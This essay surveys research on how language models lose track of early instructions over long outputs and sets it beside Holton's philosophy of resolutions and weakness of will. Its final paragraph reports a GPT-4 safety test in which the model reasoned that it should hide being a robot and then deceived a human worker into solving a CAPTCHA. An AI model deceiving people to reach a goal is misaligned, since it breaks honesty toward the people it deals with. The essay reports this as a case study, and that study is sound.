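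### How an early instruction loses influence

Constant rates leave out the most common explanation of drift, which is that an early instruction gets a shrinking share of attention. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read. If it spreads the weight evenly, a prompt of P tokens has the following share after the model has generated t more:

share = P/(P + t)

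If an attention head spread its weight evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive half the attention after 200 generated tokens, a quarter after 600, and 2% after 9,800. Real heads don't spread their weight evenly. A head that gave every prompt token ten times the weight of a later token would still give this prompt 17% after 9,800 tokens. But as long as that ratio stays fixed, the prompt's share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of generated tokens.

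Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in the network's internal state as it reads later text. Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written passage and compared the residual streams at matching positions. Because the passage was the same, any difference had to come from the prompts. Over passages of up to about 2,000 tokens, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the position in the passage. An α of 1 would match the eventual decline for an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens.

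Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, it was 0.66 after training and 0.36 before, so a passage ten times as long would leave about 22% of the difference in the trained network and 44% in the untrained one. Untrained networks keep more because later tokens absorb information about the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. Training weakened relay within roughly the first billion tokens. The size of the original difference hardly affected the rate, and the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the difference made by changing one word.

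Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. For a network with L layers, under two conditions on its internal values, the difference is at most a constant times

P(L + ln t)^(L−1)/t

so it must eventually vanish almost as fast as 1/t. The constant makes this useless at ordinary lengths. The limit becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In layers 1 to 3 of the trained Pythia-160m, Δ was typically 17 or 18, which for a 200-token prompt means billions of tokens. The measured exponents are thus separate findings, and the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts them. They come from Pythia models of up to a billion weights and Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion, none of which had been through instruction tuning for these measurements, let alone training to reason.

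Using the same passage after different prompts also separates what the network retains from what the text carries. In a small preliminary experiment, Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. By token 512, the classifier could no longer recover details, phrasing or genre, but it identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% by chance. Yet under a shared passage, the prompt's language faded from the trained Pythia's residual stream about as fast as a one-word detail. Language probably persists in free writing because a French prompt leads to a first sentence in French, which leads to a second. Qwen's free writing is also a real example of something like the two-state chain. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of its 32 outputs switched language, mostly to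 Chinese, its dominant language.

Format may work in the same way. Once an answer has run to several paragraphs, those paragraphs may do more than the distant plan to keep the next line from starting with a hyphen. In the cycling example, the model had written only notes about lights and tyres (perhaps themselves in list form) and the start of an answer, so there was little earlier prose to keep it from starting a list. If the plan's influence had faded too, the model could have started the list with nothing opposing it. This would be the confident hyphen, though results from Xiang's small models don't show how often it occurs in reasoning models.

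Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, looked for a similar decline in two models that write reasoning traces. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B worked through 60 competition problems, and another model marked the key conclusions in each trace. The researchers then inserted blank filler between those conclusions and the answer. When the filler increased this distance by 40%, the last layer's attention scores for the conclusions fell by 19.2% in Qwen and 3.3% in Gemma. These scores are from before the softmax, so the decline is in addition to the dilution of attention that any longer text causes. The percentages mean little, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score would change the percentages without changing where the attention goes.

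### What a measure of drift can show

Lower attention and shifting internal states are easy to measure, but they don't necessarily cause later failures. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) combine them with the model's uncertainty about the next token in a Fatigue Index. The index gives 40% of the weight to attention to the prompt, 35% to how far the uncertainty lies outside a normal range, and 25% to how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. The researchers use "fatigue" as an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

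On one set of questions, the index separated the most repetitive outputs from the rest almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.98 where guessing gives 0.5. Loss of attention to the prompt by itself scored 0.31, worse than guessing, because the repetitive outputs tended to come from runs with more attention to the prompt. Marwah and colleagues gave attention the largest weight because they expected it to reflect instruction-following, but they tested for repetition, in outputs of at most 120 tokens. A prompt's share of attention also tends to fall as the text gets longer, so the index could rise throughout a long answer that followed every instruction.

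High attention is also an unreliable sign that an instruction is working. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on a problem when the same query already contained earlier reasoning, which the paper attributes to diluted attention. The deeper layers still put up to 32.9% of their attention on the system prompt, but it acted as an attention sink, meaning that heads attended to it without taking much information from it. Xiang also found that attention was a misleading guide to how much of the prompt survived.

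The most direct warning comes from *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026), which compared prompts optimised for a classification task with meaningless padding of the same length. Both shifted the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, with much the same overall structure, but the padding made performance worse. Adding an optimised prompt's average shift to the network had no more effect than adding a random shift of equal size. But transferring the exact shift for each input closed 83 to 92% of the gap between two prompts' next-token probabilities. So part of the change in internal states affected the output, but that part couldn't be identified from the average.

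They did not study long outputs, but explanations of drift over long outputs need the same two checks: a placebo, and an intervention that transfers the supposed cause from one run to another. The Fatigue Index has passed neither. Xiang's evidence is stronger, because the shared passage rules out differences in the later text and another experiment changed the attention directly. But the main exponents describe only the part of the difference that is common to many passages, which is worryingly similar to the average shift that had no special effect in Gemma. In the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the whole difference faded more slowly than the common part, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57 compared with 0.58 to 0.67. It is unclear how much of either difference affects what a model writes.

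### Extra attention and reminders

If dilution causes the fading, cancelling it should preserve the prompt's influence. Xiang tested this by raising the attention scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text, so that a head spreading its attention evenly would give the prompt a constant share. In the trained Pythia-160m, α in the last layer measured fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage, and α fell only to 0.53. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16.1% with the prompt boost and 10.3% with the placebo. A boost half as strong lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity by only 2.6%.

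Xiang then gave instruction-tuned Qwen models the system prompt "answer only in French" and had them write 2,048 tokens. At half strength, the boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-weight model. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, that share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to at least 56%. A constant boost of the same average size kept the larger model in French equally well. Extra attention therefore helps, but a correction that grows, as the dilution formula suggests, has no clear advantage over a constant one.

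*SINKTRACK* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses the attention sink. Models tend to give the first token a lot of attention however long the text becomes, so the method writes information from the prompt into that token's internal state. Overwriting the token's stored value outright made the output meaningless. A gentler version raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on a test of reasoning about images from 44.1% to 66.9%, but raised Gemma3-12B's average over four image tests by only 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues regard drifting attention as a direct cause of forgetting. Their gains don't establish this, because making the prompt more prominent might help even if the model had forgotten nothing.

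A simpler remedy is to repeat the important text near where the model is writing. Lei and colleagues had models restate their main conclusions three times during a trace. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and test, by 1.65 points on average, but the outputs were longer. Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 of a conversation, and the estimated resting level for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. For some models, drift resumed after the reminder.

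*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Model judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without a reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

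A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the later decline by 22 to 27%, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35 to 38%. Sending these messages only when the ratings had moved did no better overall than a fixed schedule. The effect was also short-lived. Each message was visible for a single reply, and ratings held roughly steady over intervals with a message but dropped by about five points over intervals without one. (Those intervals include the steep decline at the start, which exaggerates the contrast.)

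The most effective method used a second model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness in the current situation. This slowed the decline by 87%, but it requires repeated ratings and an extra model. The instructions were also based on the questionnaire the judges used, so part of the gain may come from steering the student towards that questionnaire.

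Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that these models had simply lost the description, since restoring all of it helped much less than naming the missing behaviour. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models gave answers that fitted the persona when asked about it directly, but drifted from it in open conversation. In those cases the models could still draw on the persona when a question called for it, but it no longer had much influence on the conversation.

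## Holton's account of weakness of will

On the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, whether the runner on the sofa was weak-willed depends on what Monday's decision was for and why she dropped it, not on what she thinks best on Tuesday. Holton set out this view in a 1999 article and developed it further in work leading up to his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009).

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* Holton describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. The man is akratic, because he acts against his own judgment. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time to a rare steak, we would also call him weak-willed. But suppose instead that he cheerfully admits he is inconsistent, and says he has never intended to give up meat and never will. Holton finds this man odd, and even blameworthy, but not weak-willed, because he never resolved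 to stop.

### The conditions for weakness of will

The first condition is that the person has made a resolution. Any intention settles a question, so that we can stop deliberating and make other plans around the answer. A resolution also has to protect that answer from later temptation. Suppose someone wants to work this evening and thinks it best, but knows that by the evening she will want to do something else more. She can decide now to work, and that decision is meant to hold when her desires change. In the 2009 book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the work and a second-order intention not to let anything deflect the first.

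Second, she must revise the resolution, by changing it or dropping it. Feeling the temptation is not enough, however strong it is.

The third condition is that the person revises the resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Holton missed this condition in 1999 and credits the philosopher Alison McIntyre with pointing it out. A smoker might become convinced, on poor evidence, that cigarettes are harmless, and so drop his resolution to quit. He would be unreasonable but not weak-willed, because the resolution was meant to defend against craving, not bad science. If the craving itself led him to believe the bad science, he could again be called weak-willed.

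Finally, revising a resolution shows weakness of will only if the revision is unreasonable. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like. After one day the thirst is far worse than expected. Someone who drinks at that point gives in to the desire the resolution was meant to defeat, but doing so is reasonable, because the reason for the resolution was trivial and the desire is justifiably strong. Refusing to drink would be stubborn. Strength of will therefore means keeping resolutions when that is reasonable, rather than in all circumstances.

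If the first condition fails, the person is at most fickle. A man who plans to eat at one restaurant and then decides he'd prefer another has changed an ordinary intention, which he didn't form to resist temptation. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, describe Holton's 1999 scheme as having two forms of irresoluteness: caprice, when the intention is an ordinary one, and weakness of will, when it is a resolution.

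McIntyre doubts that we always have to settle whether a revision was reasonable. *Weakness of Will* summarises a 2006 paper in which she argues that people who give in to a temptation they expected have tried and failed to manage themselves, and that this is a defect in itself, even if the resolution was silly. On her view, the thirsty man who drinks is open to slight criticism, but he would be open to much more if he held out, so she doesn't call every such failure irrational.

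### Revision, reconsideration and rehearsal

Someone usually reconsiders a resolution before she revises it, but she may well reconsider it and end up keeping it. Holton thinks the resolution is suspended while she reconsiders. It was useful as a fixed point for other plans, and it isn't fixed while she is asking whether to keep it.

An agent who reopens the question under temptation usually abandons her resolution. The desire may overwhelm her judgment, so that she gives in while thinking that she shouldn't. It may corrupt her judgment, so that giving in now seems best. Or it may move her so fast that she never reaches a judgment. Holton compares reopening the question to unbolting a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, after which nothing holds the water back.

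By 2009 Holton regarded the corruption of judgment, which he calls judgment shift, as the normal case. Part of his explanation is that people can see they are about to give in. They find it uncomfortable to believe both "I ought not to smoke this" and "I am going to smoke this", and the second belief is hard to shake, so they change the first.

Never thinking about a resolution is a safe way to keep it if the action it requires has become automatic. If you make yourself get up at six every day to run, after a while you are out of the door before you have given it any thought. But most resolutions are directed against something automatic, such as lighting a cigarette. A smoker who is trying to stop has to notice when his hand goes to the packet, and he can hardly do that without thinking about cigarettes.

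He needs something in between, which Holton calls rehearsal. He reminds himself of the resolution, and perhaps of his reasons for it, without suspending it. Rehearsal and reconsideration are two ends of a continuum, and one easily turns into the other. Holton cites a finding that dwelling on the rewards of holding out makes people more likely to give in when those rewards are not much larger than the rewards of yielding, because temptation makes holding out seem less rewarding.

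Trying not to think of something, such as the number two, tends to bring the thought on. But it is quite easy not to work through a long multiplication, or not to imagine every turn on the way home from work, because these take many steps in a fixed order and you can stop after the first. Holton suggests that revising a resolution is more like the multiplication. A smoker can't help thinking of a cigarette, but he may be able to avoid going through the case for having one. This is an argument by analogy, and Holton says he knows of no studies that test it.

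### Willpower

Holton's main rivals think that people always act on their strongest desire. For example, a smoker might prefer giving up soon to never giving up, but whenever someone offers her a cigarette, she would rather smoke it than refuse it, since one more will do little harm. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will accept every cigarette and never give up.

A defender of the desire theory can say that a smoker who has resolved to quit also wants to be a person who keeps resolutions, or that she believes she will quit for good if she refuses this cigarette and never will if she smokes it. Either addition might be enough to make her refuse. Holton objects that keeping a resolution would then just be a matter of a stronger desire prevailing over a weaker one, which isn't how it feels, since it usually takes felt effort.

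Holton makes a similar complaint about a theory on which people act on the strongest of their desires and resolutions. His own theory adds willpower, an ability people exercise by making an effort not to reconsider their resolutions. He uses the word only for cases that take effort, so the habitual early runner shows strength of will without using willpower.

Holton's evidence that resolutions work by blocking reconsideration comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments on children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. The ability to wait appeared at around four or five, and by six almost all the children had it to some degree. Children who could see either the two cookies or the single one did far worse than those who could see neither, although Mischel had expected that seeing the two cookies would help them hold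 out.

In Mischel's experiments, the children who succeeded in waiting covered their eyes, sang, or made up games with their hands and feet, and one took a nap. Sometimes a child quietly repeated, "I'm waiting for the two cookies." Holton takes this to be rehearsal of a resolution. He thinks seeing a cookie made waiting harder because it prompted the children to reconsider. When Mischel encouraged them to think of the cookies as unreal, seeing them no longer had this effect.

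This fits Holton's theory, but it fits others too. Mischel measured how long the children waited, not whether they reopened the question. A cookie in plain view might make a child want it more, in which case covering her eyes weakens the desire and she needs no special ability to wait. Holton also accepts that the child who fell asleep used hardly any willpower, in Holton's sense, while sleeping.

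Holton based his claim that willpower is a separate ability on experiments about what psychologists call ego depletion. People who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were on offer gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. People who had suppressed their feelings during a film squeezed a handgrip for less time afterwards. Holton also noted that recovering alcoholics relapse more often when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and that these states threaten all of a person's resolutions at once. It is simpler to suppose that one ability has weakened than that every desire has grown. He concluded that willpower is rather like a muscle, in that it tires with use but tires less in people who practise (by working on their posture, for instance).

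Holton acknowledged that none of these experiments supports his conjecture that willpower works by blocking reconsideration, and that the benefits of practice might come from greater confidence. The 2025 revision of *Weakness of Will* reports that researchers have increasingly questioned the depletion model, and that several philosophers now describe self-control as a skill, or a set of skills, that need not take effort.

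If the model fails, Holton loses his best reason for comparing willpower to a muscle, and the theory that the strongest desire or resolution wins becomes harder to dismiss. His definition of weakness of will is unaffected, because it concerns which resolutions people drop and why, not how they keep the others.

Holton also never thought that most people give in because their willpower has run out. They usually could have held out but decided that it was too hard, often while telling themselves that there was no good reason to continue. Similarly, someone squeezing a handgrip lets go when it hurts, but would probably last a few more seconds for a large sum of money.

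### Can it be rational not to reconsider?

For Holton's account to work, refusing to reconsider a resolution must be reasonable, at least much of the time. If it never is, people who keep their resolutions are just stubborn. But a resolution seems to create a reason that wasn't there before. For example, imagine a young, healthy smoker who would do well to quit fairly soon. She has a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to quit today, but not if she has resolved to quit next week, even though the cigarette would have the same effect on her health either way. Bratman calls this bootstrapping and thinks it unacceptable, because if deciding to do something gave us a reason to do it, we could justify any action by deciding on it.

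Holton replies that a resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the desire she resolved against prompts her to do so. Once she has reopened it, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many and may not be decisive. He compares her with people whose god punishes them whenever they do a long division correctly. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but sane. Always deciding in favour of old resolutions, whatever the arguments, is like learning to get the answers wrong, while declining to reopen them is like avoiding long division.

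The justification is practical: people with this habit do better at reaching their long-term goals. But the habit has to have limits, and in 2004 Holton proposed some provisional rules, which Cohen and Handfield quote. A tendency not to reconsider is rational

- if the person is facing the temptations that the resolution was for, or
- if her judgment would be worse now than it was when she made the resolution.

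A tendency to reconsider is rational

- if her reasons for the resolution no longer hold,
- if circumstances have turned out importantly different from what she expected, or
- if she made an important mistake in her original reasoning.

These rules often conflict. A person whose judgment has shifted under temptation will usually believe that circumstances have changed or that she made a mistake, and sometimes she will be right. Holton doesn't offer a formula for such cases. He says that people have to learn from experience which rules to trust, and that those prone to self-deception should lean towards not reconsidering.

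Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is an extreme case of this. Someone will pay you a fortune if you now form the intention to drink a toxin later. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no other harm. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and you get the money before the time comes to drink. By then drinking would only make you ill, so it seems rational to change your mind. But if you can see that in advance, it is unclear how you can form the intention at all.

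Holton thinks that if you reconsider in the toxin case, you should certainly decide not to drink. Whether you should reconsider is a harder question, because his rules support both answers. You already have the money, so the reason for the resolution is gone, but the resolution was meant to withstand exactly this wish to avoid being ill. He adds that the habit of not reconsidering has to be unreflective, because anyone who stops to ask whether to reconsider has already started reconsidering. Hardly anyone meets toxin cases often enough to form such a habit for them.

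In a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet suggests how the toxin puzzle differs from an ordinary resolution. The smoker who resolves to quit thinks that changing her mind later would be a mistake, so she can reasonably hope that she won't reopen the question, whereas the person with the toxin thinks that changing her mind will be the right thing to do. This seems correct, and it gives Holton a distinction that his rules lack.

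In *Resolutions provide reasons*, Bales and Handfield (2021) argue that Holton conceded too much to the bootstrapping objection. In their example, the Cookie Monster resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some, wants them badly, and comes to believe, falsely, that he will stop after one. They say that even given this belief he shouldn't eat one, because he resolved not to. On their view, the resolution is itself a second-order reason that changes how much his other reasons count.

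This doesn't let people justify anything they like, because Bales and Handfield restrict it to resolutions that are rationally formed and rationally kept, and it is hardly ever rational to resolve to stab yourself. If they are right, the Cookie Monster's resolution gives him a reason to hold out even after he has begun to reconsider, whereas on Holton's view it may not.

### What people call weakness of will

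Holton originally also claimed that his account captures what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will" and that philosophers invented the link with akrasia. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested this on students. When he asked them what the phrase meant, about 15% mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't do, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided not to do. When he offered both descriptions, 49% chose the first, 33% the second, and 18% neither.

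Mele also told participants about Joe, who thinks it would be best to quit smoking on New Year's Eve but never decides to. Joe breaks no resolution, but 80% agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". Mele concluded that acting against either one's judgment or one's resolution is enough for weakness of will.

Holton and Joshua May replied in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010). They point out that Joe says he will have to psych himself up to make the decision, so readers may think that he resolved to decide and then failed. "Some weakness" is also very easy to agree to. And when Mele reversed the statement to say that Joe did *not* display any weakness of will, only 58% disagreed, where one would expect about 80%.

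They then ran their own experiments, using stories in which the character acts against their judgment, breaks a resolution, does both, or does neither. Each participant read one story and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the character displayed weakness of will. The first experiment used a different story for each combination. In one, a dieter eats doughnuts, and in another, a Victorian wife plans an affair that she thinks is wrong and goes through with it. In the second experiment, every story was about a man called Carl and a skydiving course.

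| The character | Different stories (97 people) | Skydiving stories (274 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against judgment and breaks a resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Acts against judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Breaks a resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Does neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Breaking a resolution raised ratings by about 1.2 points in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second, and acting against one's judgment raised them by about 1.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Neither failure alone took the average much above the midpoint of 4. May and Holton conclude that both Holton and Mele had been wrong about ordinary usage. In their view, typical cases of the ordinary concept have several features, and people are less willing to apply it to cases with fewer of them.

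In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao thinks philosophers have neglected the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgment. One of the skydiving stories fits this possibility. Carl's doctor has advised him not to jump, and Carl agrees that it would be best not to, but he resolves to jump anyway. On the day he is terrified, repeats the resolution to himself, and jumps. People slightly disagreed that his will was weak, with an average rating of 3.00.

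The skydiving ratings were about a point lower throughout, and May and Holton suspected this was because skydiving is morally neutral. So they tested the effect of moral content directly, with 117 students. In their vignettes, Phil resolves to stay in and catch up on his reading, either for a French class or for a neo-Nazi group, but goes out with his friends instead, either to watch a film or to pick fights with immigrant children. Participants rated him more weak-willed when he went out to pick fights than when he went to watch a film (5.73 against 5.23 for the French student, and 5.52 against 4.89 for the neo-Nazi). What he had resolved to read made no reliable difference. The effect of how he spent the evening only just reached statistical significance, so it is a rather weak explanation for the whole drop in the skydiving ratings.

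These surveys refute a claim about how people use words, but the unrepentant meat-eater still differs from the one who keeps breaking his vows, whatever people call them. The surveys also don't test Holton's last condition, because none of the experiments varied whether it was reasonable to drop the resolution.

### Breaking a resolution without revising it

Dodd (2007) holds in *Weakness of will as intention-violation* that a person can be weak-willed by violating an intention she never revises. Someone who has resolved to quit smoking might light a cigarette while still intending to quit, disgusted with herself as she does it. Holton's definition requires a revision, and she doesn't seem to have made one, but it would be strange to deny that she is weak-willed.

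Holton could reply that she drops the resolution for the moment when she lights up, whatever she feels about it. He allows that temptation can work faster than judgment. But if every act against a resolution counts as revising it, revision is no longer a separate condition, and his definition is much the same as Dodd's. It seems better to admit that someone can fail in two ways, by changing her plan when she shouldn't or by keeping it and not carrying it out.

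### Is the second intention any safer than the first?

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, criticizes the view in Holton's 2009 book that a resolution consists of two intentions. The second, an intention not to reconsider the first, is supposed to protect the first from temptation. But it is unclear why temptation would not weaken the second intention too.

Her argument depends on a principle about means and ends. If a rational person seems to have a reason for some end, she will seem to have an equally strong reason for whatever is the only rational means to it. Now suppose that she has resolved not to eat doughnuts, and there is one in front of her. The argument goes:

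1. The temptation makes it seem that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. The only rational way to break the resolution is on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't rationally intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her first intention.
4. Giving up an intention rationally means reconsidering it first, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
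5. Reconsidering while still intending not to would itself be irrational, so she seems to have a reason to give up the second intention.
6. Giving that up rationally also means reconsidering it first.

The reason is as strong at the end as at the beginning. Holton needs the early steps to explain why temptation threatens a simple intention, and Liberman argues that he can't accept those steps and reject the later ones. Willpower doesn't help in general, since there is no reason to expect people to have more of it for the second intention than for the first. A third intention, not to reconsider the second, would be vulnerable in the same way.

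She proposes that a resolution is an intention plus a *desire* not to reconsider it. People often act against their desires without being irrational, as when they would like to be at the beach but go to work, so the fifth step of the argument no longer follows. Desires also come in degrees, which would explain why some resolutions are firmer than others.

In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) doubts that this is an improvement. Temptation usually takes the form of a desire, and it easily overwhelms other desires. Liberman expects the desire not to reconsider to survive because it rests on the wish to be an effective agent who carries out her plans. But effective people don't keep every resolution. A runner who never departs from her training plan, for example, is likely to get injured. Bruxvoort thinks a person facing the doughnut can all too easily decide that being effective can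 wait until tomorrow.

Holton has a partial answer to both. On his view, not reconsidering is an ingrained habit, and a habit that keeps someone from weighing their reasons again doesn't have to give them a stronger reason. Still, Liberman seems to have shown that a second intention adds no protection merely by being about the first. If resolutions work better than ordinary intentions, the habit or the effort must explain why, and the evidence on how those work is the part of Holton's theory that has held up least well.

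### Resolve as part of being an agent

Cohen and Handfield accept Holton's idea that resolve works by stopping deliberation, but they reject his justification for it. Their main example adapts one from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Rosemary is pregnant and doesn't want the baby. Her religious and moral convictions lead her to judge that she shouldn't have an abortion, but she decides to have one anyway. At the clinic she loses her nerve, mostly from fear of the pain, and goes home. She ends up doing what she thought best all along, yet she seems to have shown weakness of will twice, first when she decided against her judgment and again when she abandoned that decision out of fear.

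To explain the second failure, Cohen and Handfield distinguish three abilities that a rational agent needs. The first is to judge what is best, the second is to form intentions that match that judgment, and the third, resolve, is to stop deliberating when more deliberation would do harm. When Rosemary leaves the clinic, her resolve has failed.

They then apply Holton's rules to her. At the clinic door she is frightened and her judgment is poor, so a tendency not to reconsider would be good to act on. But she has also learned that she fears pain more than she expected, and a tendency to reconsider in light of new information is good too. Either way she would be acting on a beneficial tendency, so it seems that she can't go wrong, which makes rationality too easy. Adding finer and finer rules would not help, because they would eventually amount to a rule to do whatever benefits her, and the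 habit would no longer matter.

They propose instead that creatures like us can't be agents at all without resolve, whether or not it benefits us on a given occasion. Our temptations vary from hour to hour and our reasoning takes time, so if we couldn't hold on to our conclusions, we would never act on them. They quote Dostoevsky's underground man, who thinks so much that he has never been able to begin or finish anything.

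For Holton, a person is irresolute if she abandons a resolution when her judgment has changed only because the temptation is now close, or when her options were evenly balanced from the start. She is not irresolute if the reasons have really changed, unless she is using them as an excuse. For example, a jogger who reads that jogging does no good may drop his plan, but not if his real motive is laziness and the article only gives him a pretext.

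The test is whether resolve in that sort of case benefits a typical person, so someone who happens to benefit from constantly changing her mind is still irresolute. Cohen and Handfield admit that they can't defend all this conclusively, and "typical" is imprecise. But their question, whether the reasons changed or only the person's distance from the temptation, is easier to apply than five conflicting rules.

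### Giving in with open eyes

People who break a resolution may or may not still believe that they should have kept it. One smoker who resolved to quit lights up thinking, "I shouldn't be doing this," while another decides that, after the week he has had, a cigarette is the best thing for him. For Holton, both are weak-willed if their resolutions were sensible. Only the first is akratic, so he is the more irrational of the two on the traditional view, according to which akrasia is the clearest form of irrationality.

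McIntyre thinks this is backwards because it gives people an incentive to rationalise. They could escape the more serious charge by talking themselves into what they were about to do. She argues that failing clear-eyed is usually better than failing after rationalising, and that keeping one's reasons in view under strong temptation can be "a modest accomplishment". Her view fits well with judgment shift. The second smoker has lost both his resolution and his grasp of why he made it, while the first has lost only the resolution and will presumably find it easier to try again the next day.

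### Resisting in the moment, or arranging things beforehand

Willpower, as Holton describes it, is a form of synchronic self-control, in which a person resists temptation while it is present. In diachronic self-control, the person acts earlier so that there is less to resist later. *Weakness of Will* cites studies from 2022 and 2023 suggesting that most people mean synchronic self-control when they talk about self-control. It also cites evidence that diachronic self-control, including help from other people and from one's surroundings, may work better. People known for self-control may be good at arranging their attention and habits so that temptation seldom becomes strong enough to need resisting.

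Bruxvoort argues for this second approach on philosophical grounds. Temptation changes which reasons stand out, so the moment of temptation is a bad time to rely on weighing them. In her example, Vinny has resolved to spend Saturday working, and then his friends invite him to a vineyard he loves. He expects to give in, so he tells them at once that he'll come. She objects that he has treated his own action as something to forecast, like the weather. He could have done the work on Friday night, or arranged dinner with his spouse on Saturday, which would leave time for work but not for the vineyard. She thinks it would be best to become the sort of person who isn't tempted.

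The psychologist George Ainslie's proposal falls between the two. He thinks that people are drawn to small, immediate rewards, and that they resist by treating today's choice as evidence of what they will do in future. A smoker might reason that if she smokes this cigarette, she will probably smoke the next, so much more is at stake than one cigarette. People resist in the moment, but their resistance depends on rules they set earlier about what counts as a lapse.

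Holton's account has room for both approaches. A person makes a resolution beforehand, and she can keep it by effort, by habit, or by staying out of the room with the cookies. But his definition doesn't cover a failure to prepare. Cohen and Handfield think people are sometimes weak-willed because they made no resolution against a temptation they should have foreseen. For Holton, such a person may be careless or akratic, but she can't be weak-willed, because weakness of will requires a resolution and she never made one.

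## What could count as a resolution in a reasoning model

A model can be weak-willed in Holton's sense only if it has a resolution to revise. To find out whether it has one, we can look for a state in the model that does what a resolution does for a person. People form resolutions partly to defeat contrary inclinations, so the state has to settle what the model will do, persist until the time to act, guide the steps in between, and resist the inclinations it was formed to defeat. Asking the model is less useful, because it may write "I have resolved to avoid lists" merely because those words are likely at that point.

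### Four tests on the cycling answer

Each of these four requirements suggests an experiment on the cycling answer, where the model plans to write plain paragraphs and later begins a list.

| Requirement | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Settles what to do | Change the state from prose to a list, run the model many times, and see whether the format of the answers changes too. |
| Persists | Remove the state after 100, 300 or 600 tokens, and see whether lists still become more common. |
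| Steers later steps | See whether changing the state also changes the model's notes and drafts, for example from fragments to linked sentences. |
| Resists the contrary pull | Ask a question that calls for ten separate items, which makes a list more likely, and compare answers with and without the state. |

To steer a model, a state must do more than affect one token. If a state made the hyphen unlikely and the model numbered its points instead, the state would have changed the output without producing paragraphs. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations, which concern what to do rather than how things are, help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions vary. By that standard, a state that directs the model towards prose should also keep it from marking list items with numbers, asterisks or dashes.

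The resistance a resolution provides must be able to fail. Otherwise nobody could ever break a resolution, and there would be no weakness of will. So the list in the cycling answer doesn't prove that the model had no resolution. We would need to know whether the model writes lists less often with the state in place, across many runs and under some pressure.

To count as a resolution, the state must also be formed to overcome a contrary tendency. A plan to answer in English is not a resolution if the model was never likely to use another language. Even in a model that tends to use bullet points, "I will answer in plain paragraphs" may just be a routine note of what the user wants. One way to check is to compare how often the model writes a formatting plan when the user asks for paragraphs and when the user asks for bullet points. If the rates are the same, the plans probably have nothing to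 do with overcoming a habit.

### The user's instruction

The user's request does fairly well on some of these tests. It makes one format right and the other wrong, and it stays in the input throughout, though its influence may fade. But a request isn't yet a resolution. When a customer orders soup without salt, no one has resolved anything about cooking it until the cook decides to leave the salt out.

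According to *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a language model has no will or intent of its own, and the person using it typically supplies the intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a harder case from safety tests of GPT-4. The model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason in writing, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was, and then deceived the worker. The paper describes this apparent intention as "wholly determined in context" by the goal people had given the model, but allows that such planning may count against the claim that models can't form communicative intentions at all.

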